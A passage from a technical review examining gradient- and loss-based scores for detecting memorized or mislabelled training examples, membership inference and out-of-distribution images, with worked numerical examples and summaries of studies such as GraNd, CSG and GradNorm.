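$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - p + \epsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - p - \epsilon)\big].$$

This function is a triangular spike that rises from 0 at $p - \epsilon$ to 1 at $p$, then falls back to 0 at $p + \epsilon$ and stays there. The half-width $\epsilon$ determines how many neighbouring inputs the mechanism also affects. A very narrow spike affects almost nothing except $p$.

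Suppose the target at $p$ is 1 and the loss is the squared error $(f(p) - 1)^2$. The prediction is exactly right, so the loss and its gradient are both zero for every $\epsilon$, and a gradient detector cannot distinguish a wide spike from a narrow one. Lowering the bias of the first unit by 0.005 changes the output at $p$ to $1 - 0.005/\epsilon$ and the loss to $(0.005/\epsilon)^2$. This loss is 0.000025 when $\epsilon = 1$ and 0.25 when $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the same small change to one parameter raises the loss 10,000 times as much for the narrow spike.

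This example supports Adam's argument, but it doesn't show that a detector needs a long trace. The second derivative of the loss with respect to that bias is $2/\epsilon^2$, which is 2 for the wide spike and 20,000 for the narrow one, so curvature measured at the trained parameters would distinguish them. This works because the squared loss stays curved even at a perfect fit. With cross-entropy, the curvature vanishes along with the residual, so a detector needs a perturbation large enough to leave the flat region around the trained parameters.

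### A hard example and a memorized one

The two-class case shows how large that perturbation has to be. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss becomes the logistic loss $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. The sensitivity $s$ is here the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. If the margin changes linearly with the parameters, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to every parameter changes the margin to $m + \tau s z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

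Compare a hard example that the model handles with general features ($m = 2$, $s = 1$) with a memorized example that it fits confidently through a fragile mechanism ($m = 10$, $s = 10$). These numbers are invented, but the rest follows from them:

| Quantity | Hard but general | Memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 0.127 | 0.000045 |
| Gradient norm, $s/(1 + e^m)$ | 0.119 | 0.00045 |
| Curvature along the margin's gradient, $s^2 e^m/(1 + e^m)^2$ | 0.105 | 0.0045 |
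| Expected rise in loss, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.00053 | 0.00003 |
| Expected rise in loss, $\tau = 1$ | 0.056 | 0.87 |

The starting loss, the gradient norm and the curvature all rank the hard example higher, and only the larger perturbation ranks the memorized one higher. With $\tau = 1$, the memorized example's margin has a standard deviation of 10, so the noise flips its prediction about 16% of the time, sometimes producing a very large loss. The noise flips the hard example's prediction only about 2% of the time, and usually by a small margin.

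With noise a tenth as large, the expected rise in loss ranks the two examples in the wrong order. The order switches at a value of $\tau$ between 0.3 and 0.4. A trace that stays too close to the trained parameters therefore has the same weakness as the gradient. The claim that traces remain effective at convergence holds only for suitable sampler settings.

The result also depends on the assumption that memorized examples are more sensitive. If the memorized example had a sensitivity of 1 instead of 10, unit noise would raise its loss by only 0.00003, and it would look like the safest prediction in the dataset.

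This assumption is plausible because a network that outputs "2" for one particular 7 and "7" for all similar images has to change its output sharply over a short distance, which may require large weights, as the narrow spike does. But in a model that trains only a last layer on top of fixed features, the Jacobian depends on the features and not on the labels, so a mislabelled 7 is exactly as sensitive as the same image with the right label. Any extra sensitivity has to come from how training changes the earlier layers. Noise that affects all parameters equally would not expose the mislabelled examples in a fixed-feature model, although SGLD still might, because it protects the directions that many examples share.

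### Evidence from membership inference

Privacy researchers have tested gradient norms on fitted examples for years, but for membership inference, the task of predicting whether a particular example was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduces the task with a simple method based on loss. Training minimizes the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that an example was one of them. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) applies the same reasoning to gradients, whose norms should on average be smaller for training examples than for new ones.

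This reverses the usual rule for finding anomalies, which treats a large gradient as suspicious. The method would correctly count a thoroughly memorized mislabelled digit as a likely training example, but it would not distinguish it from a normal training digit.

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), an early large study, supports the basic premise. The researchers tracked the gradient norms of the last layer while a network learned to classify shopping records. The norms fell over time for training examples but not for other examples. They then trained a separate network to infer from the full gradients whether an example had been used in training, using examples for which they already knew the answer. Its accuracy was between 64% and 75% across five classifiers of images, shopping records and hospital records, compared with 50% for guessing.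 Attacks that used only the classifiers' predictions were between 62% and 74% accurate.

Individual models are more informative than these ranges. One image classifier, a DenseNet, fitted all of its training images and was 82% accurate on new ones. An attack using full gradients was 74.3% accurate against it, compared with 67.7% for one using only predictions. So gradients can contain additional information even when a model has fitted its training set completely. But this comparison was easier than Adam's, because the DenseNet misclassified 18% of new images, which therefore still had large residuals, whereas Adam's network had fitted the mislabelled and normal digits alike. The attack also used entire gradients, including their direction, so its success is weak evidence about the norm.

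Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, came closer to isolating the norm. They described each gradient by seven summary statistics, including several norms, and tested correctly classified examples separately from misclassified ones, which removed much of the difference in residuals. For correctly classified MNIST digits, an attack using the parameter gradients inferred membership with only 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it was between 52% and 55%.

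The exception was a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the accuracy was 69.7% with a false alarm rate of 8%. This model's average confidence in its correct answers was 99.96% for training images and 94.67% for new ones. On MNIST the figures were 99.81% and 99.75%. Gradients worked best where the residuals for training and new images still differed and failed where they were nearly the same, as expected from the vanishing-residual argument. This supports Adam's position indirectly, since Rezaei and Liu were looking for training examples in general and planted no wrong labels.

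Perturbing the parameters does not automatically help, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*, scored examples by the average rise in loss after adding Gaussian noise to a model's parameters:

$$\mathrm{MoPe}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\ell(\theta + \varepsilon; x) - \ell(\theta; x)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_x)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The approximation holds for small noise. This score is essentially the pLLC without the dataset-size factor or the sampler's pull towards low average loss.

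Li and colleagues also tested their perturbation score on MNIST, using a small network that reached 94% accuracy on its training digits and 84% on new ones. The score identified training digits with an AUROC of 0.635, while the plain loss reached 0.783. This is consistent with Adam's result, because the network had not fully fitted its training set and the loss still contained useful information. The task was also different: finding training examples rather than wrong labels. But the result shows that when training stops before convergence, a perturbation score can take more computation than the loss and be less accurate.

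The ranking of methods changed again in language models. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on Pythia, a family of openly available models, using 2,000 texts from the training set and 2,000 from outside it. On the one-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.534 for the loss and 0.557 for the perturbation score. The only gradient norm that worked was the largest entry of the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model, which reached 0.667. The norm of the parameter gradient did not work. Even the embedding gradient was useless for confident detection, because at a false positive rate of 1% it found only 0.05% of the training texts, fewer than random guessing would.

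Wang and colleagues got better results by computing gradient norms separately for each layer and training a classifier on them. Trained on 20,000 texts of known origin, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.786 on the same model, but only 0.562 on the 2.8-billion-parameter version. This suggests that reducing the whole gradient to one number discards much of the useful information. Gradients may therefore contain useful information even when an experiment finds the total norm uninformative.

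Two methods from 2026 don't rely on the size of the gradient. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. Where the fine-tuned model predicts the right token, both models usually give that token a high probability, so the comparison provides little evidence of whether the text was in the training data. The tokens it gets wrong provide more evidence, because fine-tuning on a text raises the probability of the correct token even where the model still prefers another. This applies the residual argument to individual tokens and suggests that a memorized text remains detectable as long as the model hasn't fitted all of it.

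*G-Drift MIA* (2026) is closer to a loss trace, because it moves the parameters. It takes one gradient step that raises the loss on a text, then measures how far the model's internal representation of that text has shifted and uses this shift as the signal. The premise is that the shift is more structured for training texts than for new ones.

### Recovering the signal from gradients

One reply to the vanishing-residual argument is to measure the gradient of the output instead of the loss. This gradient does not contain the residual, so it need not shrink as the loss approaches zero. In the spike example, the gradient of the output with respect to the first bias is $1/\epsilon$, which is 1 for the wide spike and 100 for the narrow one.

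For the two logistic examples, dividing the margin by the sensitivity gives a rough estimate of how far the parameters must move to change the prediction. This distance is 2 for the hard example and 1 for the memorized one, so it correctly identifies the memorized example as more fragile. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, with no sampling. The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly, which becomes less reliable over longer distances.

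An ordinary output gradient will also miss mislabelled digits if they are no more sensitive than normal ones and their loss rises more only because SGLD's avoidance of directions that raise the average loss doesn't protect them. Giving those directions less weight in the gradient comparison might help. To first order, the covariance between two loss traces compares gradients weighted in much this way. Adam's experiment includes neither ordinary nor reweighted output gradients, so it doesn't show whether the traces' success required moving the parameters or only removing the residual from the score.

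The other response is to compute the gradient norm before the network has memorized the wrong labels. Early in training, a 7 labelled "2" should still have a large residual because the network has mostly learned patterns that many digits share. Membership inference works better later in training. Nasr and colleagues tested an attacker who observed five checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) of an image classifier that several participants trained together. The attacker's accuracy was 57.4% with checkpoints from the first 25 epochs and 85.1% with checkpoints from epochs 100 to 300. They attribute the difference to the model learning general features first and outliers later. The same order should make early gradients more useful for finding wrong labels, because the network has not yet fitted the mislabelled examples.

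Scores from early in training require access to the training run or to saved checkpoints. Someone who downloads a finished model has neither, so a loss trace or an output gradient may be their only option. But anyone cleaning a dataset before training a model on it can compute the scores before the gradients vanish.

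## Mislabelled images scored while the model is still learning

Researchers have tried several gradient scores on networks that have not yet memorized the wrong labels in their training data. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs. The scores take gradients of different quantities at different points in training, and these choices strongly affect which images they flag.

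### Gradients with respect to parameters and to pixels

The gradients discussed so far are derivatives with respect to the parameters. Some scores instead use the input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. It shows how changing the image would change the loss, and it contains the residual $r$ too:

$$\nabla_x \ell = J_x^\top r,$$

where $J_x$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel value. The input gradient therefore also fades once the network fits an image.

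Input gradients are easier to separate by image than parameter gradients. An ordinary backward pass sums parameter gradients across the batch, but it normally keeps input gradients separate because each image has its own pixels.

The sizes of the two gradients are related. If the first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$, its parameter gradient is the outer product $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is again the error at the layer's output. The input gradient is $W^\top \delta$, so

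$$\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{\lVert W \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_W \ell \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for whole batches. A small parameter gradient forces the input gradient to be small unless the first layer's weights $W$ are large. A small input gradient does not imply a small parameter gradient, because the input gradient is $W^\top \delta$, which can be small even when $\delta$, the loss gradient at the first layer's pre-activations, is not.

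### A score that reverses during training

In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) describe an early score of this kind that uses the gradient of a logit instead of the loss. They take the logit of the labelled or predicted class and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels at several checkpoints. The score measures how much each pixel's gradient varies between checkpoints, averaged over pixels and normalized within each class. Because it uses the gradient of a logit, the score can stay above zero even when the network fits the image.

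Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the score reflects memorization by shuffling 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and training until the network fitted all of them. The images with shuffled labels had a different average score from the rest (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence that the score can detect mislabelled images, because with 10,000 shuffled labels among 50,000 images, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be enough to reach that p-value. A difference that small corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.51.

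When Agarwal and colleagues computed the score from checkpoints in the last three epochs, the highest-scoring test images had the highest error rates. With checkpoints from the first three epochs, high-scoring images had lower error rates than low-scoring ones. They explain that easy images dominate the early changes in the network and hard images dominate the later ones. Someone who computed the score too early and flagged the highest values would therefore collect the easiest images.

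Parameter gradients from the middle of training indicated wrong labels more clearly. Maini and colleagues trained a small ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Between epochs 15 and 20, the mislabelled images together contributed about as much gradient norm as all the clean images, which outnumbered them nine to one. They infer that a mislabelled image's gradient norm is about ten times that of a clean image.

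That inference needs care because the measured lengths are those of each group's combined gradient, not of individual images' gradients. The two combined gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. Two vectors that almost cancel must have similar lengths, however long the individual gradients that make them up. If the gradients within each group were perpendicular to one another, the mislabelled images' gradients would need to be only three times as long as the clean ones' for the combined gradients to match in length. The opposition between the combined gradients may be more useful to a detector than their norms, which discard direction.

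### GraNd and its reproduction

The GraNd score of Paul and colleagues is the average gradient norm of an example at a given point in training:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_t} \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x, y) \rVert .$$

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" averages each image's gradient norm over networks trained from different random starting points, ten in its experiments, because gradient norms from a single run early in training did not identify the useful images. The paper's second score, EL2N, averages the length of the residual instead. Discarding the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores, computed a few epochs into training, did not reduce accuracy.

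The highest-scoring images were less useful for training. Paul and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained networks on different 40% slices of the ranking. The best slice left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and when they randomized 10% of the labels, the best slice left out more of them. The top of the ranking contained mislabelled images, but also correctly labelled ones with odd angles or unusual backgrounds.

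The original 2021 version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also reported that GraNd worked before any training. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) could not reproduce this on CIFAR-10. Discarding images by their GraNd scores at initialization worked no better than discarding them at random, although GraNd scores from later epochs worked about as well as EL2N.

Gradient norms from an untrained network can't be used to find wrong labels, because changing an image's label barely changes them. In a linear softmax classifier, for example, the gradient norm is the length of the residual times the length of the input. If the untrained classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, the residual has a length of about 0.95 for every image, whatever its label, so the score ranks images by the size of their pixel values. Kirsch found a strong correlation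 between GraNd at initialization and input length in three separate implementations.

The original result came from a software bug. When the researchers asked for the checkpoint at step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

### Adding up gradients over training

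Summing over the whole run avoids having to choose one checkpoint. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose the Cumulative Sample Gradient (CSG). It adds up an image's squared input gradient norms over the training steps:

$$\mathrm{CSG}(x_i, y_i) \approx \sum_{t} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i) \rVert^2 .$$

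The idea is that networks learn memorized images later than others, so those images keep large gradients for longer. The 2025 paper on CSG defines an image's learning time $T_i$ as the first step at which its average squared gradient norm so far falls to a threshold $\tau$. Suppose an image has a squared norm of 1 for 10 steps and 0 afterwards, and $\tau = 0.1$. The squared norms sum to a CSG of 10, and their average falls to 0.1 at step 100, which is the learning time. If the gradient lasted for 50 steps, the CSG would be 50 and the learning time 500. CSG and learning time are therefore closely related by definition, and the link to memorization is the more substantial claim.

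The theory gives two bounds, according to Papernotes' *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a summary of the paper:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSG}] \le C_1\, \mathbb{E}[T] + C_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CSG}] = O(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mem}]),$$

where $\mathrm{mem}$ is the leave-one-out memorization score and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Both limit how large CSG can be. A high average CSG therefore implies substantial memorization, but a low one doesn't rule it out. The bounds also concern averages, so they guarantee nothing about a single image, and they assume a loss with a fixed maximum, which cross-entropy lacks.

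During training, the average input gradient rises, peaks and then declines, and the overall size of the network's weights does the same with the same timing. The bound on the input gradient helps explain this, because larger first-layer weights allow larger input gradients. A plausible reading is that the outputs' sensitivity to the pixels at first grows faster than the residuals shrink, and that the shrinking residuals later dominate.

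CSG agrees with the memorization scores best near the peak, so Ravikumar and colleagues suggest stopping training there, which requires monitoring only the weights. This makes CSG take up to 100,000 times less compute than the estimates of Feldman and Zhang. The stopped network is useful mainly for scoring, since its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 63%, compared with 75% after full training, according to Papernotes.

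The table shows how closely several scores correlate with Feldman and Zhang's estimates (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The last row comes from Ravikumar and colleagues' 2025 paper, which used the same types of network, and the other rows come from Papernotes.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss summed over training | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Loss summed until the early stop | 0.77 | 0.62 |
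| CSG | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Curvature with respect to the input | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Accumulation helps a great deal on CIFAR-100, where the final loss is almost uninformative. On ImageNet, CSG is barely better than the final loss, perhaps because the network has not fully fitted that larger dataset. Adding up the losses works better than CSG on both datasets. Even that score ranks the most memorized images poorly, with a correlation of only 0.40 among the top 5,000 in CIFAR-100.

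Studies also disagree somewhat about how well such scores track memorization. For CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found that Feldman and Zhang's memorization estimates did not correlate with GraNd, EL2N or the number of times a network forgot an image during training, but Ravikumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 for forgetting. The two groups used different types of network, which may explain the discrepancy.

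Randomly assigned wrong labels are easier to find. With 10% of CIFAR-100's labels wrong, Papernotes reports an AUROC of 0.990 for both CSG and the summed loss. With 30% wrong, it reports 0.994 for CSG and 0.990 for the summed loss. In the earlier paper's CIFAR-10 results at 10% noise, the summed loss reached 0.987, while the first epoch at which the network classified an image correctly reached only 0.495. Accumulation matters because a network can get an image right in one epoch and wrong in the next, which makes the first correct classification a noisy signal.

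These results are a strong baseline for the loss traces in *Interpreting Complexity*. The summed loss also summarizes a loss trace, but one recorded during training rather than along random steps around the final parameters. Anyone with the training log can compute it without SGLD or extra gradients.

### Searching for outliers among the gradients

Another approach keeps the individual entries of the parameter gradient. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, start from influence functions, which estimate how removing one training example would change the loss on a chosen set of examples. For training example $j$ with gradient $g_j$, the estimate is

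$$I_j = -v^\top g_j, \qquad v = H^{-1} \sum_z \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z),$$

where the sum runs over the chosen set and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. A negative value marks the example as harmful. Inverting $H$ is very expensive for a large network, but $v$ is the same for every training example, so only $g_j$ distinguishes them.

Chhabra and colleagues reason that most examples help a converged model, so the gradients of the harmful minority should be outliers. They look for these outliers with an Isolation Forest, which Adam applied to loss traces, or with a threshold on the gradient norm. Neither method uses $v$, so both lack information about which direction is harmful and can also flag rare but useful examples with unusual gradients.

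A small synthetic test illustrates the danger. The researchers trained a network on 250 points in two crescent-shaped classes, with 20 points mislabelled. Norm thresholds separated mislabelled from correct points with 98% accuracy, the Isolation Forest with 96% and exact influence scores with 90%, compared with about 92% for flagging nothing. Removing the points flagged by the forest and retraining raised test accuracy from 90% to 96%, but doing the same with the norm thresholds lowered it to 87%. The norm thresholds may have removed a few correct points that the network needed near the boundary between the classes, but with 100 test points, a three-point drop is too small to establish this.

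The simple norms did better on real labelling mistakes. Chhabra and colleagues used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from crowdworkers, removed 5% of the training images and retrained the model. A norm threshold gave the best accuracy in all four settings. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, where 40% of the labels were wrong, filtering by the sum of the gradient's absolute values raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.2%. On CIFAR-100, filtering by the Euclidean norm raised it from 57.4% to 61.4%.

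The advantage over scores that use only predictions was small. Removing images according to the model's confidence in the given label reached 83.7% and 60.5% in the same two settings, and neither norm beat this confidence score in every setting. These figures measure the benefit of removing images, not the share of removed images that were mislabelled.

### Hard images and wrong labels

A gradient norm cannot directly reveal whether a label is correct. It depends on the disagreement between the label and the network's current prediction, and the network can be wrong. The following invented cases show the residual for a ten-class network that has learned common patterns but has not yet memorized exceptions:

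| Image and label | Network's prediction | Residual length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog labelled "dog" | 95% dog | 0.05 |
| Ordinary dog labelled "truck" | 95% dog | 1.38 |
| Unusual dog labelled "dog" | 10% for every class | 0.95 |
| Unusual dog labelled "truck" | 10% for every class | 0.95 |
| Dog that looks like a cat, labelled "dog" | 95% cat | 1.38 |

Early residuals can separate an ordinary mislabelled dog from an unusual dog that leaves the network unsure, but not from a correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat. They also cannot show whether an unusual dog's label is right. GraNd, CSG and the summed loss have the same problems because they depend on the residual. The variance-of-gradients score does not use the residual, but late in training it also gives high scores to correctly labelled objects with cluttered backgrounds or unusual viewpoints.

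Even a perfect measure of memorization couldn't tell wrong labels from rare correct examples, since networks memorize both. In Papernotes' figures, the loss summed up to early stopping correlates better with memorization than CSG does, but it is worse at finding wrong labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, its AUROC is 0.847, against 0.994 for CSG.

The high AUROCs partly reflect how the researchers introduced the label errors. A random wrong label usually names an unrelated class, like the dog labelled "truck". People's mistakes are more likely to involve ambiguous images, for which the correct label may also produce a large residual. On random errors, an AUROC of 0.99 still leaves many false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of the wrong labels means also flagging 5% of the correct ones. Even when 10% of all labels are wrong,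 about a third of the flagged images are correctly labelled.

Gradient direction might help if a trusted set shows which directions are useful. Maini and colleagues found that the gradients of clean and mislabelled groups strongly opposed each other, but they did not compare wrong labels with rare correct ones. Without such evidence, these scores are safer for choosing images for a person to check than for deleting images automatically. Agarwal and colleagues recommend their score for selecting images for human review. Paul and colleagues advise caution about discarding high-scoring images without a validation set, since some may be the only examples of a rare group.

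### The effect of batch normalization

The network's design can change the scores even when the images and labels stay the same. Doan and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used batch normalization, on four image datasets with 1% or 5% of the labels wrong. They measured parameter gradient norms after training to convergence. The mislabelled images had clearly larger norms than the clean ones in the networks with batch normalization, but the two groups were harder to distinguish in the networks without it.

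This is an exception to the expectation that gradient norms stop working once the residuals have nearly vanished. Batch normalization replaces a signal $h$ inside the network with

$$\gamma\, \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The gradient that passes through is multiplied by roughly $\gamma/\sigma$. Doan and colleagues argue that images the network has not yet fitted push $\gamma$ up, while ordinary images largely determine $\sigma$, so the ratio grows during training.

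Multiplying every image's gradient by the same factor wouldn't change their ranking. The gap can widen if mislabelled images depend more on the signals with the largest ratios, as Doan and colleagues suggest. They also compared CIFAR-10 images with similar losses and still found larger gradient norms with batch normalization, which suggests the cause is higher sensitivity rather than larger errors.

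Batch normalization also affects which checkpoints count as early. In Doan and colleagues' simplified model, it speeds up memorization of an outlier by a factor of about $(\gamma/\sigma)^2$ in large batches. If $\gamma/\sigma$ were 1.5, memorization would take less than half as many steps, so epoch 20 could fall before memorization in one network and after it in another.

Batch normalization makes the per-sample gradient ambiguous. During training, the output for one image depends on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its batch, so its gradient changes with the other images in that batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored averages instead, which can give the same image a different gradient norm at the same parameters.

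Some scores transfer between networks. Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N scores over ten runs of one architecture and used the rankings to choose training images for another. But this doesn't justify reusing a gradient-norm threshold on a different network. Someone cleaning a dataset could instead deliberately mislabel a few hundred images, train the intended network, and check which score and checkpoint best separate those images from the rest. This test would be a better guide to random errors than to the mistakes people make on ambiguous images.

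## Photographs from outside the training distribution

A deployed classifier receives images without labels, and some of them show things that were not in its training data. A model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories will still assign one of those categories to a photograph of a plant that fits none of them. A detector should flag such photographs so that nobody relies on the prediction.

The scores for mislabelled images compared the prediction with a recorded label. These photographs have no recorded label, and for an unknown plant none of the available labels would be right. Computing a gradient therefore requires choosing a target for the loss. The target can be uniform, giving every class the same probability, or it can be the class the model predicts. This choice largely determines whether a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar image or a familiar one.

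### GradNorm

The best-known detector of this kind is GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021). It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ to the prediction $p$, a measure of how far the prediction is from treating all $K$ classes alike. This divergence differs from the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. GradNorm takes the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights $W$ and adds up the absolute values of its entries:

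$$S(x) = \lVert \nabla_W D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\Vert\, p) \rVert_1 = \lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| p_k - \tfrac{1}{K} \right| .$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector entering the last layer. The first factor is the size of the features, and the second is how far the prediction is from the uniform target. Huang and colleagues expected familiar images to get confident predictions, which are far from uniform and therefore produce large gradients, so GradNorm flags images with small gradients as out-of-distribution.

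The main test of GradNorm used a ResNet trained on ImageNet and four collections of images whose classes did not overlap with ImageNet's: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, GradNorm also accepted an average of 54.7% of the unfamiliar images. The best rival, the energy score, which is computed from the logits alone, accepted 71.0%. The paper reports this difference as a 16.33-percentage-point improvement in the false positive rate, because it counts ImageNet images as the positives, reversing the convention in which anomalous images are the positives.

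The product of the feature size and the output term had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.747 for the feature size alone and 0.817 for the output term alone. Using the whole network's gradient instead of the last layer's lowered the AUROC to 0.811.

### Why the ranking reverses

Suppose a model with three classes makes a confident prediction for one image and an unsure prediction for another. The table shows the Euclidean length of the residual for each target:

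| Prediction | Uniform target | Predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|
| Confident: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Unsure: (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.11 | 0.74 |

A confident prediction is far from uniform and almost identical to its own predicted class, so its residual is larger than an unsure prediction's when the target is uniform and smaller when the target is the predicted class. If unfamiliar images tend to get unsure predictions, they will have small gradients with a uniform target and large gradients with the predicted class as the target. Adding up absolute values, as GradNorm does, gives the same two rankings.

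Huang and colleagues observed this reversal in their experiments. With the predicted class as the target, unfamiliar images had larger gradients than familiar ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Even after they reversed the sign of the score, the false positive rate on the SUN scenes was 48 points higher than with the uniform target.

The feature term may explain why the predicted class works so much worse. On this network, familiar images tended to have larger features, which increase their gradients. This makes familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate with a uniform target, where the familiar ones should have larger gradients, but harder with the predicted class, where they should have smaller ones. If the confident prediction above belongs to a familiar image with features twice as large as those of the unfamiliar one, its gradient under a uniform target is about 15 times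 as large as the unfamiliar image's, up from about 7. With the predicted class, the unfamiliar image's gradient is the larger one, but only by a factor of about 15, down from about 30.

A high "GradNorm" score can indicate a familiar or an unfamiliar image, depending on the paper. *DAVIS* (2026) describes GradNorm as a score that is larger for familiar images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the name for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the predicted class as the target, and expects larger values for unfamiliar images.

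Differences in the target don't explain every conflicting result. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a gradient measures how much a network would have to change to represent an input properly, so unfamiliar inputs should have larger gradients. Lee and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and found much larger gradients for photographs and house numbers than for digits. The gap shrank when they trained on CIFAR-10 and again when they trained on ImageNet.

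Lee and colleagues use a target that marks every class as present, which differs from a uniform target because their loss is binary cross-entropy. This loss normally treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so its residual depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, the logits (4.6, 0, 0) produce the confident prediction in the table. Subtracting 5 from each leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but increases the length of the binary cross-entropy residual from 0.71 to 1.53 (before averaging over the classes). Lee and colleagues also measured gradients in every layer, where sensitivity can matter more. The table therefore explains the reversal between two targets for the same loss, but not their result.

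The ranking can reverse even when the target stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested GradNorm on two networks trained to read house numbers. On a ResNet, its AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 for six collections of unfamiliar images. On a DenseNet, it was between 0.38 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing, because unfamiliar images usually had larger GradNorm scores than the house numbers.

### Whether the gradient is needed

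GradNorm can be computed from just the features and the predicted probabilities. An ordinary forward pass produces both, so no backward pass is necessary. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that other combinations of the features and probabilities work better.

The first experiment compared seven gradient scores on six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, training on one dataset and treating another as out-of-distribution. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.906, but its output term alone, without the features, reached 0.935. ExGrad, a gradient score introduced in the same paper, averages the gradient norm over labels drawn from the model's prediction. It reached 0.925, and its output term alone reached 0.933. These differences are small compared with the variation between pairings, so they are better evidence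 that gradients were unnecessary than that using them hurt detection.

On ImageNet the features did matter. GradNorm's output term alone had an average AUROC of 0.816, and multiplying it by the size of the features, which gives GradNorm itself, raised this to 0.864. But multiplying the feature size by the energy score instead gave 0.879, with a better result on each of the four collections. The energy score is

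$$E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k} ,$$

where $f_k$ are the logits. Unlike the softmax probabilities, it retains their overall level. Igoe and colleagues reached 0.917 by also changing how they measured the size of the features, though they acknowledge that they chose this measure using the test data.

They also tested whether a large gradient means that the network lacks the features it needs for an unfamiliar input. A network can fit one image to an arbitrary target without learning new features, for example by making all its predictions less confident. They therefore added one training image from each class to the loss, so that the network would have to keep distinguishing familiar images while fitting the new one. If large gradients came from missing features, the whole network's gradient should have detected unfamiliar images better than the last layer's. It did worse, with an average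 AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.925 for the last layer.

This is good evidence against that explanation for the scores they tested, but weaker evidence against all uses of gradients. The last layer's gradient is the outer product of the features and the residual, so a forward pass provides all the information in both its size and its direction. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on how errors pass back through the network, so two images with identical final features can have different gradients there.

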